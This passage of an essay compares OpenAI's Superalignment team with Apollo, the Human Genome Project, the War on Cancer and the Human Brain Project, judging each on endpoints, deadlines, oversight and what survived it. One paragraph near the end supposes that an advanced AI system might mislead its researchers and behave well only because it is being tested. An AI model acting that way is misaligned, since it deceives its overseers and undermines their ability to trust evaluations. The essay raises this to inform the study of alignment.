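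Much of the disagreement is about whether people will be able to learn from failures. Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times, survive and correct their mistakes, and he argues that no single new model will be so far ahead of the others that its failure is decisive. Bowkis and colleagues think developers can no longer rely on learning from failures once a mistaken safety assessment could lead them to release a system capable of catastrophe. The record so far fits both views, because every failure that researchers have learned from involved a model too weak to do that much damage.

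## How does the goal compare with earlier science missions?

Governments have set scientists large goals with deadlines since at least the 1960s. Apollo and the Human Genome Project met theirs. The War on Cancer and Europe's Human Brain Project did not deliver what their supporters promised, but both continued for years afterwards. Superalignment had a firm date, as Apollo did, but in most other ways it was more like the two programmes that fell short.

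### Two tests for a mission

In "Three rules for technological fixes", published in Nature in December 2008, the science policy researcher Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson asked when more research is likely to solve a social problem quickly. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their three conditions:

- The technology itself embodies most of the link between cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
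- People can judge the results by relatively uncontroversial criteria.
- A standard technical core already exists, and the research improves it.

Vaccination meets all three conditions. Protection comes mostly from the vaccine itself, so vaccination succeeds even in a badly run health system. People can see whether fewer children fall ill, and researchers have been improving the same basic technology for two centuries. Teaching children to read does much worse on all three, and no method has become dominant after a century of research.

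Sarewitz wanted governments to continue research that fails these conditions but to describe it as exploration, with success possible "only over the long term and with a significant chance of failure".

The conditions are a rough guide. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. For example, Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without an established theory or a standard core to improve. The three economists suggest that experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule and combine the scores so that a zero on any rule makes the total zero. One simple way is to multiply the scores, so a technology that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.08, although its average is 0.63. Clear results then can't make up for a technology that doesn't act on the problem, but this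 method would probably have ruled out Volta's battery.

The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber offered a different test in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973). They described problems such as poverty and crime as "wicked" problems, which have no stopping rule. A chess player knows when the game is over, but a planner working on poverty stops because the money or patience has run out, or because the result seems good enough. Rittel and Webber added that solutions to such problems can't be tested conclusively, and that planners can't experiment freely because every serious attempt has lasting consequences.

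Nobody will ever finish exploring space or studying genetics, but the planners of Apollo and the Human Genome Project each chose a part of that work that people could finish.

### Apollo

US President Kennedy (1961), in *Excerpt from the 'Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs'*, asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. He requested $531 million for the first year and estimated that the space programme would need another $7–9 billion over the following five years. Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*.

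Kennedy already had good evidence that a Moon landing was possible. Logsdon (1970) reports in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* that NASA had been studying the idea since 1959, and that by February 1961 a NASA group had concluded that a landing by 1967 was feasible. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun said the United States needed rockets with ten times the performance of the Soviet ones, but no one thought this required a scientific breakthrough. Logsdon concluded that governments should copy Apollo only when they know with high probability that the objective is feasible.

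The deadline also left two years of slack beyond NASA's target of 1967. NASA needed most of it, landing the first astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the deadline. Before the landing, it flew missions that each tested part of the journey. The Gemini flights, for example, showed that two spacecraft could dock and that a crew could survive two weeks in space.

Political support for Apollo was less steady than people now remember. Logsdon writes in *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011) that Congress cut NASA's budget by 10% in 1963, after it had roughly doubled in each of the previous two years. Kennedy ordered three reviews of Apollo that year. The last review considered slowing or cancelling the programme and concluded that neither was better than continuing.

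Apollo's funding also came early, peaking in 1966, three years before the landing. The Planetary Society argues that space projects without enough early funding leave hard problems unsolved and miss their deadlines. OpenAI's loosely worded compute pledge, by contrast, allowed most of the compute to arrive in the final year.

Apollo's clear endpoint made the programme easy to judge but also easy to stop. NASA's 1973 budget proposal stated that Apollo had accomplished its planned objectives and needed no more money. By then the White House had cancelled the last three planned landings. Logsdon blames the deadline for some of what followed, because it led NASA to choose the rocket and spacecraft most likely to reach the Moon in time, and these proved of little use for any later programme that politicians would pay for.

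### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of reading the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its planners told the US Congress that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) led the American effort with the Department of Energy. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) declared the project complete in April 2003 at a cost of $2.7 billion.

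The planners had defined a "finished" sequence as one with no more than one error in 10,000 letters and no gaps except in regions that existing technology could not read reliably. They aimed to finish 95% of the part of the genome that contains genes, and the project finished 99%, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

This endpoint allowed both errors and gaps. An error rate of one in 10,000 permits 300,000 mistakes across three billion letters. NHGRI later estimated that the 2003 sequence covered about 92% of the genome, which leaves some 240 million letters unread. Another consortium published the rest in 2022. The project had still met its own standard, and because that standard was public, critics could see exactly what it had left out.

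The Human Genome Project's planners set interim targets in a series of five-year plans. They revised the first plan early, in 1993, because the work was going faster than expected. Collins, Patrinos and colleagues presented the last plan in 1998, in *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. It moved the finish date up to the end of 2003. *Human Genome Project Goals for 1998–2003* also lists a working draft of 90% of the genome and a finished sequence of one third of it, both due by the end of 2001.

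Other targets covered the speed and cost of sequencing. The laboratories had to be able to finish 500 million DNA letters a year for less than 25 cents each. By November 2002 they could finish more than 1.4 billion a year for less than 9 cents each. At 9 cents each, three billion letters would cost $270 million, compared with $750 million at 25 cents.

The target to "develop genomic-scale technologies" was vague. The Department of Energy recorded it as met by listing techniques that researchers had developed between 1994 and 2002, and almost any useful invention could have gone on that list. The vagueness did little harm because nobody needed this target to decide whether the sequence was finished.

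The project is also an exception to Logsdon's advice about feasibility. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended it in 1988, recalled that its members weren't sure an accuracy of even 99.9% was possible. But they knew how to check whether a letter of DNA was correct. A laboratory could sequence the same stretch again and compare the results, so researchers could measure how accurate each new method was long before they had a complete genome.

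The project's funders, rather than an independent judge, declared it a success. But the laboratories had put their data online as they produced it, so anyone could look for errors. NHGRI also wanted an impartial process for checking quality.

The funders, NHGRI and the Department of Energy, also pledged a percentage, each setting aside 3–5% of its genome budget to study the ethical, legal and social effects of the research. People could check this every year because the budgets were public, whereas OpenAI promised a fifth of an amount it never disclosed.

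### The War on Cancer

After the Moon landing, campaigners argued that enough money and determination could also defeat cancer. A 1970 congressional resolution called for conquering it by 1976, the bicentennial of American independence. In *Shooting for the Moon*, Aberlin quotes President Richard Nixon asking for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon".

Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. It authorised about $1.5 billion over three years, provided for new cancer centres and let the National Cancer Institute send its budget request directly to the president. It also created a three-member panel to monitor the programme. The Act did not set a date for a cure or define success.

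No cure had been found by the anniversary. Cancer is a large group of diseases with different causes, and in 1971 researchers did not understand most of them. They have made the most progress where a technology acts directly on the cause or the tumour. Combinations of drugs now cure most children with leukaemia, and vaccines against human papillomavirus prevent most cases of cervical cancer. Preventing lung cancer, by contrast, meant persuading millions of people not to smoke. Issues in Science and Technology uses this example to explain why the Moon landing, which required no change in ordinary people's behaviour, is a poor model for other programmes.

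Experts also disagreed about how to measure success. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 1986, John Bailar and Elaine Smith argued that the United States was losing the war on cancer because the death rate had risen, even after adjusting for an ageing population. Defenders of the programme pointed out that more patients were surviving for five years after diagnosis.

Both could be right. Suppose a man will die of a tumour at 73 whatever his doctors do. If they find it when he is 70, he dies within five years and lowers the five-year survival rate. If a screening test finds it when he is 67, he counts as a five-year survivor, although he lives no longer.

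The National Cancer Institute did adopt a measurable goal in the 1980s of halving the 1980 cancer death rate by 2000, but the rate was only slightly lower in 2000. The institute survived this failure as well, and the death rate has now fallen by about a third from its peak in 1991. In 2016 Barack Obama called for America to cure cancer "once and for all", and in 2022 Joe Biden's administration set a new target of halving the death rate within 25 years.

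### The Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in a 2009 talk that scientists could build a detailed simulation of the human brain within ten years. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of its two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The project also covered brain data, medicine and new kinds of computer, but the simulation attracted most of the attention.

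Researchers had no agreed way to tell when someone had simulated a brain. Suppose a supercomputer runs a model of a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and produces the same electrical rhythms as a sleeping person. One neuroscientist might call that a success, while another might want the model to recognise a face. Researchers also didn't know how much detail a simulation needed. They had mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm by 1986 but still could not fully predict its behaviour from the map.

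The project began in October 2013. The following July, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter of protest, and hundreds more later signed it. They thought the approach was too narrow and objected to a plan to remove research on cognition from the project's core. They asked for an independent review of the project's science and management, and threatened to boycott its funding if the Commission did not act.

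A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in its March 2015 report. It found that publicity about simulating the whole brain had raised unrealistic expectations. The project's board replaced the three-man executive committee that included Markram. The work shifted towards tools that other neuroscientists could use, including a brain atlas and a shared computing platform called EBRAINS.

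The Human Brain Project had spent about €600 million by the time it ended in September 2023, with the EU paying roughly two-thirds. It had become famous for promising to simulate a whole human brain, but later replaced that promise with aims it could achieve. Nature reported in August 2023 that the project had not produced such a simulation. Scientists praised its detailed maps of some 200 brain regions, but critics thought its findings were too fragmented to provide a new understanding of the brain.

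### Superalignment beside the four missions

| | Apollo | Human Genome Project | War on Cancer | Human Brain Project | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Astronauts land on the Moon and return safely | 95% of gene-containing DNA read with 99.99% accuracy | None | None agreed for simulating a brain | None; the aim was to convince the machine learning and safety community |
| Deadline | End of the 1960s | End of 2005, later 2003 | None in the Act; campaigners hoped for 1976 | Ten-year programme, to 2023 | July 2027 |
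| Milestones | Test flights | Numerical targets in five-year plans | No dated steps towards a cure | Planned results for each funding phase | Loosely defined results for mid-2025 and mid-2026 |
| Control of resources | Congress, every year | Congress, and funders abroad | Congress, every year | European Commission and partner institutions | OpenAI's executives, every quarter |
| Outside review | Congress and the White House | Advisory committees; public data | Presidential panel; independent researchers | Commission's reviewers; mediation committee | None required |
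| Duration | 1961–1972 | 1990–2003 | 1971 to the present | 2013–2023 | July 2023 to May 2024 |
| What remained | NASA's facilities, but little reusable hardware | Public DNA sequence and cheaper sequencing | Cancer centres, treatments and basic research | Brain atlas and EBRAINS | Four papers, and related research at Anthropic |

Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions gave OpenAI little reason to promise a solution in four years. The team had a technical core to improve, RLHF, but Leike didn't expect the eventual methods to resemble it. RLHF also embodied the link between cause and effect only while people could judge a model's work. An automated researcher would be even less of a direct fix, because people would have to evaluate and apply its proposals. There was also no uncontroversial way to judge the result.

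The announcement also mixed the two kinds of promise that Sarewitz wanted to keep apart. Sutskever and Leike called the team a "basic research bet", which suggests exploration with a real chance of failure, but they gave it four years to solve the problem.

Alignment has several features of a wicked problem. It has no obvious stopping point, since a method that works on one model may fail on the next. Researchers also can't safely use trial and error to find out whether a superintelligence is aligned. OpenAI left the choice of human values to others, which removed one source of endless argument, but the remaining problem was still more like curing cancer than landing on the Moon.

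The resemblance to the War on Cancer has become clearer since 2023. "Alignment", like "cancer", covers many problems, and researchers have made the most progress on those they can measure. In 2026, Anthropic's agents reduced ten well-studied failures, but they had benchmarks for all ten. Like the cure of childhood leukaemia, this is real progress, but it is little help in predicting when the remaining problems will be solved.

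The Human Genome Project is a more favourable comparison. Its planners also started without the tools to finish and planned to improve them first, much as the Superalignment team wanted to build an automated researcher. This weakens the objection that OpenAI should not have set a goal without knowing how to reach it. The bigger problem was that alignment researchers had no reliable way to measure how far an AI system could be trusted, whereas genome researchers could measure the cost and accuracy of each new sequencing method.

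The Human Brain Project had the most similar goal. In both cases, well-known scientists promised an extraordinary result by a given date, although their colleagues disagreed about the approach and nobody had defined success. Neuroscientists published a protest against the Human Brain Project nine months after it began, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after about the same length of time. But the Human Brain Project got a review, new leaders and a narrower aim, and it lasted another nine years.

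### Where the comparison fails

The four missions were public programmes, while Superalignment was one team of about 25 people inside a company. Apollo employed around 400,000 people at its peak. Superalignment was closer in size to a large university laboratory, although its goal sounds like a national mission. It would be unfair to expect such a team to have a presidential panel or a series of five-year plans.

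No statute created the Superalignment team or protected its budget, and OpenAI did not need outside approval to close it. Congress could have cancelled Apollo too, and reviewers considered that option in 1963, but Congress would have had to defend the decision in public.

The reasons for the deadlines also differed. Kennedy chose his because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and NASA could not control how fast Soviet engineers worked. Sutskever and Leike chose theirs because superintelligence might arrive within the decade, and their own employer was one of the companies trying to build it. OpenAI could therefore have given its researchers more time by developing its models more slowly, although competitors might have carried on. Its progress on those models also made the team's problem more urgent, whereas the size of the human genome was fixed.

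Missing the deadline would also have mattered more for Superalignment than for Apollo, because an alignment method that arrives after a misaligned superintelligence may be useless. If NASA had landed on the Moon in 1971, the United States would have lost prestige and perhaps the race, but the landing would still have worked.

An advanced AI system might also try to mislead the people studying it, which nothing studied in the other missions could do. A tumour can become resistant to a drug, but it doesn't change its behaviour because a doctor is watching. An AI system might behave well because it is being tested, and a good result would then be weaker evidence of success than an accurate DNA sequence or a safe landing.

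Finally, ten months is too short a time to compare results. Ten months after Kennedy's speech, NASA had a plan for Apollo but very little hardware, and it had not yet decided how its astronauts would reach the lunar surface. It chose a separate landing craft that July. In the same amount of time, the Superalignment team had at least published its first experiments.

### Why the public programmes outlived their promises

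The War on Cancer and the Human Brain Project both missed their best-known goals but still produced useful science, partly because their funding was not tied solely to those goals. Campaigners had hoped for a cure for cancer by 1976, but the National Cancer Act did not require one, so funding continued after that year. The Human Brain Project funded many kinds of research besides the brain simulation, and its partners could continue most of that work after the project's aims changed.

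Both programmes also supported people in many places. The National Cancer Act helped create cancer centres across the United States, which gave patients, universities and local politicians a reason to defend the budget. The Human Brain Project funded research at more than a hundred institutions in Europe. Its critics mostly wanted to change how it spent the money, and some hoped to receive part of it. Pomeroy, president of the Lasker Foundation, which campaigns for medical research, describes the search for cancer cures as a marathon that is "critically dependent upon public support". She has an interest in that support continuing, but the history supports her claim.

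Logsdon found something similar at NASA. In Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that Apollo left behind a coalition of employees, contractors and politicians from Texas to Florida. The coalition kept the space programme going after it had met its goal and lost its urgency. He thinks the result was mixed, because the coalition also resisted change.

The Superalignment team had little of this support. All its members worked for one employer, and its outside grants programme was less than six months old when it closed. Its main allies were its two leaders, and both had resigned. OpenAI could also take away the team's chips more easily than Congress could take away a cancer laboratory, because the company could switch them within days to other work, such as finishing a product for launch.

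Survival is a poor measure of a programme's value. A vague goal can let a programme's leaders avoid admitting failure, and some of the money for cancer and brain research might have done more good elsewhere. But a long-lived programme can also benefit from unplanned discoveries. In 1976, the year campaigners had chosen for a cure, researchers reported that a cancer-causing gene carried by a chicken virus had come from normal cells. That finding changed how biologists understood cancer and, decades later, led to drugs that target particular mutations.

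Superalignment's research has continued, mostly because Leike and some of his colleagues took it to Anthropic. OpenAI kept the team's unpublished results and any unfinished experiments. The Human Genome Project's laboratories, by contrast, released their data throughout, so if the project had closed early, other researchers could have continued from where it stopped.
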